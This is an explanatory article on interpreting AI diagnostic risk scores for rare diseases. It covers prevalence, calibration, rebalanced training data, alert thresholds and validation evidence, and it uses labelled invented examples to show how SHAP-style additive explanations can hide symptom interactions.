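# Explanations of AI diagnoses: what clinicians need to know about a model to read its risk score

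## What a diagnostic model, a risk score and an explanation are

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes information about a patient and estimates which disease the patient has, or how likely one particular disease is. Developers usually build one by running an algorithm on the records of past patients with known diagnoses. The algorithm finds patterns that separate people with the disease from people without it, and the model applies those patterns to new patients. Many models produce a risk score, a number for how likely a patient is to have, or to develop, a condition. An explanation is additional output that relates the score to the patient's findings, for instance by listing the symptoms and test results that raised or lowered it. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the study of methods for producing such explanations.

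### What goes in and what comes out

Models differ in how much patient data they use. PREDICT, a heart-risk score in use at about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices, takes 12 pieces of information and estimates the chance of a cardiovascular event within five years. Its developers derived it from data on 401,752 patients and 15,386 events, according to *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025). Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, used a neural network that takes 55 vital signs, laboratory values and personal details, many of them recorded repeatedly, and scores the risk that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

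Other models take X-rays and scans, genetic data or written notes. Tools for rare diseases, such as Exomiser, match a patient's features against known diseases or genes, but someone first has to code those features using a standard vocabulary, the Human Phenotype Ontology. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, can take the clinician's notes without this coding.

A diagnostic model's output may be a score, a ranked list of diseases or written text. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 radiologists that compared three formats: a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, and a diagnosis with step-by-step written reasoning.

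Prevalence is the share of a given group of people who have the condition. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of patients scored 5% have the condition. An uncalibrated model can also output "94%", and the number doesn't measure its own reliability, because a model can give a high probability to a wrong answer. Many models add up evidence in log-odds rather than probability. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). Equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. With natural logarithms, adding one unit raises a patient's probability from 1% to about 2.7%, but from 50% to about 73%.

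### Rare diseases

Rare Diseases International, working with the World Health Organization, describes a rare disease as a condition with a "specific pattern of clinical signs, symptoms, and findings" that affects at most 1 in 2,000 people in any WHO region. The legal limit is also 1 in 2,000 in Europe, but it is 1 in 2,500 in Japan and a total of 200,000 people in the United States. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* (Lucano, 2026) counted 6,527 rare diseases in the July 2025 release of Orphanet, the reference inventory that a French public institute maintains. Rare diseases together affect an estimated 329 to 624 million people, although about 85% of them each affect fewer than one person in a million.

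In *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, the most common 11% of the rare diseases accounted for 98% of the patients. Most of the others would have fewer than ten cases in a region of ten million people, which is very little data for an algorithm to find patterns in.

Accuracy seems to fall as diseases get rarer. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) pooled 19 evaluations and found that the models ranked the correct disease first in 43.3% of cases. The figure was 52.0% on one collection of test cases and 21.7% on another in which more than half the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. These figures could be too high, because Nguyen and colleagues rated every evaluation at high risk of bias, mostly because the test cases might already have been in the models' training text. They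 could also be too low for current models, because 11 of the 19 evaluations used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

Doctors also find these diseases hard to diagnose. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 patients and relatives in 41 European countries. A confirmed diagnosis took an average of 4.7 years from first symptoms, but half the patients had one within about nine months, and a quarter waited five years or more. Almost three quarters reported at least one misdiagnosis. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through patient organisations and social media, and the averages exclude people still without a diagnosis. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, which covers 7,909 patients in one part of Italy, reports a lower mean of 3.4 years, with 46% waiting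 more than a year.

### Findings that act together

The word "pattern" in the WHO-backed definition matters for explanations because a diagnosis can depend on a combination of findings. Orphanet defines atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a rare genetic disease, by a triad: anaemia from the destruction of red blood cells, a low platelet count and acute kidney failure. Each of these has many causes that are more common than the syndrome, but the three together point to it.

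Interaction is the part of a score's change that comes from findings being present together, beyond their separate effects. The diagnosis of phaeochromocytoma, a tumour that releases adrenaline and related hormones, is an example. The tumour accounts for 0.1% to 1% of cases of high blood pressure, and its classic symptoms are attacks of headache, sweating and palpitations, which many people without it also have. Soltani, Pourian and Davani (2016), in *Does this patient have Pheochromocytoma?*, pooled each symptom's likelihood ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of disease, and found 2.2 for sweating, 1.9 for palpitations and 1.6 for headache. If 0.5% of a group of patients with high blood pressure have the tumour, any one of these symptoms raises the probability to only about 1%. All three together had a pooled ratio of 6.3, which raises it to about 3%. A 1981 French study of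 2,585 patients put the ratio at 14.6, which would raise it to about 7%.

Whether this is interaction depends on the scale. In percentages, the three separate increases add up to a risk of just under 2%, so even 3% is more than their sum. On the log-odds scale, where multiplying odds becomes adding, the separate ratios combine to 2.2 × 1.9 × 1.6, or 6.7. The pooled ratio of 6.3 is no higher than that, so it gives no sign that the symptoms add to each other's effect. Only the French figure suggests that the symptoms together raise the risk more than their separate weights imply. But that study found just 11 tumours, the confidence interval around the pooled figure runs from 0.2 to 183, and the studies used different kinds of control group, so the evidence cannot settle the question. *Pheochromocytoma and Paraganglioma* reports the triad in 24% of cases, so a model that responded only to all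 three symptoms together would miss about three patients in four.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

A readable model is one whose full calculation a person can inspect and follow. PREDICT, for example, is an equation with 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms, so anyone can look up which combinations of predictors it uses. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) lists more flexible readable models, including the generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per finding, and the explainable boosting machine, which can include a limited number of interactions between findings. An opaque model's calculation is too complex for a person to follow directly. Neural networks are opaque, as are large collections of decision trees such as XGBoost.

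For an opaque model, developers add a "post hoc" explanation after building the model. They use a second method, which often changes the inputs and records how the score responds, to produce a simplified account of the model. Unlike the printed equation of a readable model, this account can misdescribe the model. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, whether or not the model is right.

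Developers have traditionally accepted opacity in exchange for accuracy. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for clinicians, says this trade-off is increasingly contested and that there is a strong argument for using a readable model wherever it performs comparably to an opaque one. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, also prefer readable models for high-stakes decisions, but they warn that the classical kinds can oversimplify when findings interact in complex ways. This is a serious objection for rare diseases, since a plain logistic regression includes only the combinations of findings that its builder put there. Rule-based models partly address the problem by stating combinations in a form clinicians can read. In an illustration from Padmanabhan and colleagues, a heart-disease model adds 1.2 to the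 risk of a patient who is over 60, has no chest pain and shows a certain flat segment on the heart tracing. However, a patient may trigger several overlapping rules at once, and a long enough list of rules is no longer practical to read.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one patient's score, and a global one describes the model's behaviour across many patients. A clinician at the bedside usually wants a local explanation, while a hospital reviewer deciding whether to buy the tool needs both, and neither kind can replace the other. As Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, a finding with little influence on average can be critical in a small subgroup, and patients with a rare disease are almost by definition such a group.

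### The main forms of explanation

The most common form of explanation for data from patient records gives each finding a contribution. In an additive explanation, each contribution is a single number, and the numbers sum to the difference between the patient's score and a reference score. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10%, the patient's risk is 15%, and the explanation assigns +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication. Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies and found that SHAP was the most popular method for such data. SHAP is a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for a model's prediction. A finding's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all orders in which the findings could be added.

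Every contribution of this sort depends on the comparison patients, the patient or patients used as the baseline for measuring each finding's effect. Brown and colleagues used the median of 100 randomly chosen patients. Changing the comparison patients can change the contributions even when the patient and the score stay the same.

The explanation also depends on the method used. LIME, another common technique, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around one patient and uses that simple model's weights as the explanation. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied both methods to the same patient and the same heart-disease model. SHAP gave the type of chest pain the largest lowering effect, −0.15, whereas the LIME-style explanation gave it −0.02 and ranked the absence of angina during exercise first, at −0.13. The two methods define a contribution differently, so the disagreement does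 not prove either wrong, but a clinician who saw only the SHAP explanation would form a different view of what mattered from one who saw only the LIME-style explanation.

Heat maps colour the regions of a scan that most influenced the model's output. Explanations by similar cases show earlier patients, or typical examples, that resemble the new patient by the model's measure of similarity. How useful they are depends on whether those cases come from a relevant population.

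What-if statements, or counterfactuals, describe a change that would move the score across a threshold. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplementary oxygen would together take a patient out of the top 5% of risk. This describes the model and is not treatment advice, because turning down the oxygen would lower the score without making the patient any safer. A related form, the rule, gives a set of conditions that is enough to keep the score high whatever the other findings are. Both describe several findings in combination, which a list of separate contributions does not do.

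The newest form of explanation is written reasons. A language model writes a paragraph, in the style of a colleague's note, explaining how the findings lead to the diagnosis. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that this text may be a plausible story written after the fact, with no reliable link to the computation that produced the diagnosis.

### Three questions that people often confuse

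Whether the score is right, whether the explanation describes the model, and whether the explanation helps the clinician are separate questions. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and a good answer to one is weak evidence on the others.

Only patient outcomes can show whether a model's scores are right, and even a model whose scores match outcomes may do well for a bad reason. Some models for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. The drain is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training records for reasons unrelated to the disease. Such a model performs well on patients already under treatment but fails on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. A faithful explanation of the model would highlight the drain, but the model would still be unfit for use.

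Checking whether an explanation describes the model requires comparing it with the model's behaviour. Clinicians often judge an explanation instead by whether it matches what they would have expected. Adebayo and colleagues showed why this fails by progressively randomising the learned parameters of image models. Several popular heat-map methods kept producing similar pictures, so the maps must have reflected edges and textures in the image more than anything the model had learned. Few researchers run such checks. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of 490 radiology studies, of which 179 included explanations and one formally measured their quality.

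It takes an experiment with clinicians to find out whether an explanation helps. The main danger is overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Daneshjou and Ghassemi (2025) report on skin-disease diagnosis by 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay participants became more accurate with AI assistance, but largely because they deferred to it, and they trusted written explanations whether these were right or wrong. The physicians did best with the prediction alone, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT's institute for medical engineering (IMES). By contrast, Spitzer (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of 101 radiologists by 7.2% over a bare diagnosis. The two experiments differed in specialty, task and type of explanation, and any of these could account for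 the contrasting results.

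## Working out what a risk score for a rare condition means

Before reading the explanation of a risk score, a clinician needs to find out which outcome the score refers to, in which patients and over what period. The clinician should then look up the prevalence of the condition in the training records and in the clinic, the model's calibration, the threshold at which it raises an alert, and the number of cases behind the published figures.

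### The outcome, the patients and the time window

A risk score may refer to the chance that a patient has some rare disease or the chance that they have a particular one. *RareLens* (2026) treats these as separate tasks: recognition, which is deciding at a first visit who needs further evaluation, and diagnosis, which is identifying the disease in a patient already suspected of having one. A high recognition score is not evidence for any particular disease.

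How the developers decided who had the disease also matters. In *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* (2026), Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues tested MendelScan, a tool from the British company Mendelian that searches general practice records for signs of 34 rare diseases. They counted a patient as a case if the record contained a diagnostic code. For fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, in which soft tissue turns to bone, the code also covers other conditions. It appeared in 229 records, but published prevalence figures suggest that fewer than 20 of those patients had the disease. A model trained on that code would learn to predict the code, which is a poor stand-in for the disease.

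Interpreting a risk score depends as much on the patients without the disease in a study as on those with it. In *Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip*, Slivnick, Hawkes and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to detect a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart muscle. Their 1,263 controls all had a related condition, such as a narrowed aortic valve, thickened heart muscle or a blood disorder. These patients make for a harder comparison than healthy volunteers, but they still differ from the mix of people who come for a heart scan. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* recommends testing rare-disease models on independent populations with realistic comparison patients, because a model can do well on textbook cases and fail on milder or unusual ones.

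The time window includes both the period the score covers, such as the five years in PREDICT, and the stretch of the record that the model used. Doctors often enter symptoms and test results only after confirming a diagnosis, so a model with access to the whole record can look better than it would have been before the diagnosis. For example, MendelScan's algorithm for Turner syndrome flagged most of its patients after their diagnosis, while one of its algorithms for eosinophilic oesophagitis flagged most of them before.

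### How prevalence determines the share of false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model doesn't flag. When the model flags a patient, a clinician needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

A hypothetical disease has a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, and a hypothetical model detects it with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and the model flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 people without the disease, or 9,999 people. Of the 10,089 people flagged, 90 have the disease, or about 0.9%. The table repeats the calculation for groups in which the disease is more common.

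| Prevalence (invented) | True alarms per million people | False alarms per million people | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group to the next. They may differ, because people who reach a specialist clinic without the disease tend to resemble those who have it. In the external test by Slivnick and colleagues, specificity was 93.1% overall but 86.0% among patients doctors had already referred for a confirmatory scan.

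An alarm that is right 0.9% of the time is still informative, because it raises the patient's probability of having the condition almost 90-fold, from 0.01%. Whether that justifies another test depends on the test's cost and risk and on how much an early diagnosis would help. Overall accuracy is no guide to the model's usefulness, because the invented model is right for 99.0% of the million people, while a program that always answered "no" would be right for 99.99%. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* gives the same warning about accuracy in rare disease.

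The hypothetical model would need a specificity of about 99.991% for half of its alarms to be correct at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

### A screening tool for 34 rare diseases

MendelScan reaches specificities in that range by looking for clusters of features that rarely occur together in people without the disease. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues ran its 42 algorithms on the records of 39,655 cases and two million randomly chosen controls. The median specificity was 99.9966%, or about 68 false alarms among the two million controls, but this came with a median sensitivity of only 3.8%. For a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, an algorithm with those median values would produce about 4 true and 34 false alarms per million people. About one alarm in ten would be right. The algorithm would miss 96 of the 100 people with the disease, so the absence of a flag offers almost no reassurance.

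Cases were far more common in the study than in the population, so Boardman-Pretty and colleagues recalculated the predictive values for realistic prevalences. The median was 3.1% using published prevalence figures and 2.5% using the share of patients in the database who had a coded diagnosis. They point out that the NHS uses a predictive value of 3% as its standard for fast-track cancer referrals, and about half the algorithms would meet it.

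The choice of prevalence can greatly change the predictive value. The algorithm for Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects the heart and development, has a predictive value of 42% with the published prevalence and 11% with the coded prevalence. The coded prevalence is probably too low because it leaves out undiagnosed patients, but published estimates for rare diseases are also uncertain. A hospital could find the actual predictive value by reviewing the patients the tool flags. So far, the evidence is retrospective and comes from the tool's developer. It covers patients who already have a diagnosis, and their records may contain more of the relevant codes than those of undiagnosed patients.

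### Correcting a score from balanced training data

MendelScan produces flags, but many other models produce a probability, which the developer's choice of training patients can distort. If only one patient in 10,000 has the disease, an algorithm can be almost perfectly accurate by predicting that no one has it, so developers often train on equal numbers of cases and controls. The scores are then correct, at best, for a population in which half of all patients have the disease.

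If only the proportions differ between training and clinic, a simple correction works on the odds, which are p/(1−p) for a probability p:

corrected odds = odds of the score × (odds of disease in the clinic ÷ odds of disease in training)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the disease gives a patient a score of 90%, and the disease again has the invented prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

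1. The odds of the score are 0.9/0.1, or 9.
2. The odds of disease are 1 in the training data and 1/9,999 in the clinic.
3. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/9,999, or about 0.0009.
4. Converted back to a probability, this is about 0.09%, or 1 patient in 1,100.

When a model is trained on balanced data, its score converted to odds is a likelihood ratio. A score of 90% means the patient's findings multiply the odds of disease by 9. That is strong evidence for many purposes, but the starting odds here are 1 to 9,999. High scores that look alike on the screen can also differ widely after correction for prevalence. At this prevalence, a score of 99% becomes 1%, 99.9% becomes 9% and 99.99% becomes 50%.

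On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts about 9.2 from every patient's score. This doesn't change the order of patients, so a model can be excellent at ranking them by risk and still be wrong about each one's probability by a factor of a thousand.

The formula assumes that only the proportions of patients with and without the disease differ between the training data and the clinic. Within each group, patients must look the same in both settings. If the training cases came from a specialist centre and had advanced disease, or if the controls were healthy volunteers, a patient's findings were stronger evidence of disease in the training data than they are in the clinic, so the corrected score will still be too high.

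### What rebalancing does to calibration

Developers can balance a training set by discarding controls at random (undersampling), duplicating cases (oversampling) or creating artificial cases by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested all three on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and again on data balanced one to one, then compared the results on held-out patients with the original ratio of cases to controls.

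The study used the AUC to measure how well the models ranked patients. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Balancing lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01. Calibration generally got worse, and the Brier score, the average squared gap between the score and what happened, rose by 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method. The outcomes in these datasets affected between 1.85% and 35% of patients or measurements, so the study has no direct evidence on diseases as rare as 1 in 10,000. The odds formula suggests that the distortion would be larger for such diseases, because a one-to-one ratio is further from the true ratio.

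*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, cites a study of 1,566 prediction models on four health databases. In that study, random over- and undersampling generally didn't improve how well the models ranked patients by risk, and it made them overestimate the risks. The review also found that none of the 71 empirical studies in its own collection reported a calibration measure. A hospital reviewer therefore can't assume that developers who balanced their data checked whether doing so inflated the risk scores.

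The sources disagree about how easily developers can repair the distortion that balancing causes in risk scores. Across five public datasets, Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found an average gap between scores and observed frequencies of 0.052 without balancing, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Recalibration, which learns a conversion from raw scores to observed frequencies on separate data, reduced the SMOTE figure to 0.021. The odds formula works for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial cases also change what a typical case looks like. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, however, reports simulations in which recalibration could not always undo the harm. Liu's paper is a single-author preprint that uses a few, mostly non-medical datasets, so the less optimistic finding deserves at least as much weight. Recalibration also needs a separate patient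 sample with enough cases. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a sample with 100 cases would require about a million people.

The simplest solution is often to leave the data unchanged. Andersen and colleagues note that a developer who wants to catch more cases can usually get the same effect by lowering the alert threshold of a well-calibrated model.

### Alert thresholds

An alert threshold is the score at which the software flags a patient. Slivnick and colleagues show how its meaning depends on the group of patients. In their training data, 52% of patients had cardiac amyloidosis, and with a threshold of 50%, 96.8% of the alerts were correct. They then recalibrated the scores and set the threshold at 6%. They used a second group, in which about 1% had the disease, to tune the model. Sensitivity and specificity in this group were 89.0% and 96.2%, almost the same as in training, but only 24.0%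 of the alerts were correct. The 6% threshold was about five times the prevalence in this group.

The external test covered 597 patients with the disease and 2,122 without it at 18 sites. The model left 13% of them unclassified because its output was too uncertain. Among the rest, 78.0% of the alarms were right. This is the figure a hospital is most likely to see, and it depends on the test's 22% prevalence. If the sensitivity and specificity from these sites held at a prevalence of 1%, about 11% of the alarms would be right. The scores also tended to be too low at these sites, as expected when developers tune a model at a prevalence of 1% and apply it at 22%. Several of the authors work for Ultromics, which sells AI software for heart ultrasound.

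### When there were few cases

The uncertainty of every figure in a validation study depends mainly on the number of cases, however many controls there were. If a model detects 90 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 82% to 95%. If it detects 9 of 10, its sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

Several of MendelScan's results are based on very few patients. Its algorithm for Gaucher disease, an inherited metabolic disorder, flagged patients a median of 170 months before diagnosis, but that figure comes from only three patients, too few to establish so large a gain. The algorithm for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva flagged nobody, including the 20 patients who had the condition. An algorithm that catches 14% of patients would miss all 20 about one time in twenty, so the true sensitivity could be zero or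 modest but useful.

Calibration is even harder to check. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the expected number of cases among 1,000 patients with a score of 1% is 10, but chance alone could produce anything from about 4 to 17. Among 1,000 patients with a score of 0.09%, the expected number is less than one.

### How scores hold up outside the developers' data

There is little direct evidence on rare diseases, and most of it concerns language models that rank diseases. Nguyen and colleagues describe two systems built by further training a language model on rare-disease data. RareSeek ranked the correct disease first in 68.4% of cases from the institution that supplied its training data, but in only 39.2% of cases from an independent collection. The other system, MINT, scored 47.6% on diseases in its training set and 7.0% on diseases outside it. Some of RareSeek's drop could reflect harder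 test cases. MINT's result is more worrying, since few training sets will cover several thousand rare diseases.

The clearest examples of risk scores come from more common conditions. *Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* describes a model developed for antenatal clinics in Tanzania. Its predictive value was nearly perfect on balanced data, but fell to 14% on 120,232 new records in which 1.4% of the women had such a disorder. Its accuracy on these records was 91%, lower than the 98.6% it would have scored by always answering "no". The model could still be useful as a first filter because it caught nearly all of the 1,725 women at risk.

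Scores can also be too low. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* reports a test of a chronic lung disease model on 650 patients in China, where the disease was 2.76 times as common as the scores implied. At the threshold the developers had set for community screening, the model caught 36.9% of cases. So if a model was developed overseas or outside a hospital, a clinician can't correct for that by assuming that every score is too high.

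A model can still rank patients well at a new site where its scores are poorly calibrated. The amyloidosis model had an AUC of 0.93 in both the tuning group and the external sites, even though its scores were too low at the external sites. Developers tend to report the AUC and leave out calibration. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found calibration results for only a third of models in use. To show what this omission can hide, it describes a hypothetical model with an excellent AUC of 0.9 that adds ten percentage points to every low-risk patient's score. A patient with a true risk of 0.1% gets a score of 10.1% and crosses a treatment threshold of 10%.

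### Reading a press report: iGenRARE

The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported on iGenRARE, a system from Khalifa University that first screens hospital records for signs of a rare disease and then ranks possible diagnoses. Its developers tested it on US records of 20,238 patients, of whom 5,067 had a rare disease. According to Aamna Al Shehhi, who leads the project, it distinguished patients with a rare disease from those without one with 68% accuracy using the first hospital visit, 88% using the first two visits and 91% using the patient's full history.

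A quarter of these patients had a rare disease, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time. If "accuracy" means the share of correct answers, iGenRARE did worse than that at the first visit (68%), when an early warning would help most. If it means the average of sensitivity and specificity, or the AUC, always answering "no" would score 50%, and 68% would be a real but moderate achievement. The article doesn't define the term, and the developers don't appear to have published a paper that does.

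Even on the unfavourable reading, the system would still be of some use at 68%. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 68%, it would find about 3,450 of the 5,067 patients with a rare disease, whereas the program that always answers "no" finds none. The system would also raise about 4,850 false alarms, so 42% of its alarms would be right.

That percentage would be lower in ordinary use, because rare diseases together affect an estimated 3.5% to 5.9% of people, according to *RareLens*. At those prevalences, 7% to 12% of alarms would be correct with the same assumed sensitivity and specificity. If both were 91%, the figure for the full history, 77% of alarms would be correct in the test group and 27% to 39% at population prevalence. Hospital patients probably have rare diseases more often than the general population, so the true values might lie in between.

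The time window is again a concern for the increase from 68% to 91%, because a full hospital history may include visits at which doctors already suspected the disease or had confirmed it. The article doesn't mention whether the developers removed these visits. It also gives no calibration results, although Al Shehhi describes the list of diagnoses as a "ranking based on probability". The developers plan a silent trial next, in which the system runs on real cases without influencing care. It could supply most of the missing numbers.

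### Why an explanation cannot repair the score

An additive explanation takes the patient's score and the reference score as given and only divides the difference between them. If the model gives 90% when the true probability is 0.09%, the contributions will add up to the wrong number, even if they describe the model perfectly.

On the log-odds scale, correcting for prevalence changes the score but not each finding's contribution, so a clinician who saw only the contributions couldn't tell the corrected score from the uncorrected one. If the reference score is 50%, the invented patient's score of 90% is about 2.2 in log-odds and the reference is 0, so the contributions sum to 2.2. The correction subtracts 9.2 from both, which leaves −7.0 and −9.2, and the difference is still 2.2. The patient's risk falls from 90% to 0.09%, but every finding keeps the same contribution.

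A medically sensible explanation does not show that the score is right either. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that explanation methods describe how a model computes its predictions but reveal little about why those predictions hold in the world. They simulated hospital patients and trained a model for kidney disease that was well calibrated on new patients from the same simulation. Its SHAP explanation showed older age lowering the risk, although they had built the simulation so that age raises it. Older patients in the simulated hospital did have lower risk, because patients had been selected partly by age and partly by disease. A clinician who judged this model by its explanation would have rejected sound scores, and could likewise accept a badly inflated score from another model because its explanation lists all the expected symptoms.

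## How an additive explanation hides symptoms that act together

An additive explanation divides the gap between a patient's score and a reference score among the patient's findings. If the model responds to a combination of findings, the usual methods split the combination's effect among those findings. The clinician then sees one number per finding and can't tell whether the findings affected the score together or separately.

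### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in the 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a group of cooperating players. In an explanation, the findings take the place of the players and the change in score takes the place of the winnings. Suppose a patient has n findings. Let v(S) be the model's score when the findings in a set S have the patient's values and all the others have the comparison patient's values. The Shapley value of finding i is

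φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of findings that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of findings in the set. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the findings in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in score when i is added to S. With three findings, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains one of the other two findings, and 1/3 when S contains both.

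### Three models with the same explanation

A hypothetical model scores the risk of phaeochromocytoma from the tumour's three classic symptoms: headache, sweating and palpitations. It gives 0.1% to a patient with none of them and 6.1% to a patient with all three. An additive explanation that compares the second patient with the first divides the difference of 6.0 percentage points among the three symptoms.

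Many models could produce those two scores. A "points model" adds 2.0 percentage points for each symptom. A "log-odds model" adds 1.39 to the log-odds for each symptom, which multiplies the odds by about 4. A "triad model" leaves the score at 0.1% unless all three symptoms are present.

| Symptoms present (invented scores) | Points model | Log-odds model | Triad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
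| Any one | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| All three | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Shapley value of each symptom | +2.0 points | +2.0 points | +2.0 points |

In the log-odds model, the calculation for headache goes as follows:

1. Headache alone raises the score from 0.10% to 0.40%. The change is 0.30 points, and a third of it is 0.10.
2. If sweating is already present, headache raises the score from 0.40% to 1.59%. The change is 1.19 points, and a sixth of it is 0.20.
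3. If palpitations are already present, the change is the same, which adds another 0.20.
4. If both are present, headache raises the score from 1.59% to 6.10%. The change is 4.51 points, and a third of it is 1.50.

Headache gets 2.0 points in both models. In the points model, it adds 2.0 points at every step, so its weighted average is 2.0. In the triad model, it adds nothing at the first three steps and 6.0 points at the last, which has a weight of one third, so its weighted average is also 2.0. Sweating and palpitations get the same values because each model treats the three symptoms alike.

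Now suppose the headache turns out to be migraine and the clinician removes it from the record. The explanation gave headache 2.0 points, but only the points model's score falls by 2.0, to 4.1%. The log-odds model's score falls to 1.6%, and the triad model's score falls to 0.1%, the same as for a patient with no symptoms. A Shapley value averages a finding's effect over many hypothetical patients, most of whom have fewer symptoms than the patient in the clinic, so it is not necessarily the amount by which this patient's score would change without the finding.

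A clinician could make the same mistake in the other direction by remembering that "headache is worth 2 points" and expecting a score of 2.1% for the next patient, who has only a headache. The log-odds model would score that patient at 0.4% and the triad model at 0.1%. The clinician can't tell from the first patient's explanation which of these scores to expect.

### Findings that cancel out

Shapley values can also hide a combination completely. In another invented model, each of two findings raises the score from 0.1% to 4.1% when it occurs alone, but a patient who has both findings gets a score of 0.1%. A model could learn this if the two findings together usually indicate a different, more common disease.

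For a patient with both findings, each one adds 4.0 points to the score if it is counted first and subtracts 4.0 points if it is counted second. The Shapley value averages the two orders equally, so each finding gets a value of zero. The explanation looks the same as it would for a model that uses neither finding. But if one of the findings is a recording error, correcting it raises the score about 40-fold, to 4.1%. A zero in an additive explanation therefore does not mean that the model does not use the finding.

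### Shapley values include interactions

In the triad model, no symptom has any effect on its own, yet the Shapley values add up to the full 6.0 points. They include the interaction but divide it equally among the symptoms, so a reader can't tell from the values that the symptoms interacted. Introductions to SHAP often describe this problem slightly inaccurately. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for example, list as a limitation that SHAP "assumes that features contribute independently to predictions", but the formula makes no such assumption.

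This holds in general. Any score can be broken down into an effect for each finding alone, an extra effect for each pair, a further extra effect for each group of three, and so on. A finding's Shapley value is its own effect plus half the extra effect of every pair it belongs to, a third of the extra effect of every group of three, and so on. The breakdown for headache differs greatly between the three invented models:

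| Part of headache's 2.0 points (invented) | Points model | Log-odds model | Triad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own effect | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Its share of the two pairs | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Its share of the group of three | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A standard SHAP plot shows only a total for each symptom, which combines the symptom's own effect with its share of any joint effects. Other measures report the effects of pairs and larger groups of symptoms separately, and a reviewer can also test combinations directly on the model.

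*Beyond Feature Importance* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of 519,000 stroke admissions, says that SHAP-based explanations often overlook interactions and later says that SHAP values account for them. Both statements are defensible, because a SHAP value includes the effect of interactions but doesn't show it separately. The word "independent" probably causes some of the confusion. Many SHAP programs treat findings as statistically independent when they fill in missing values, but that is an assumption about which symptoms occur together in patients, and it doesn't stop the model from responding to them jointly.

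Comparing explanations across patients can reveal an interaction that one patient's explanation can't. If a finding has a purely additive effect, its contribution is the same in everyone who has it, given the same comparison patients. In the triad model, headache gets 0 points in a patient with headache alone and 2.0 points in a patient with all three symptoms.

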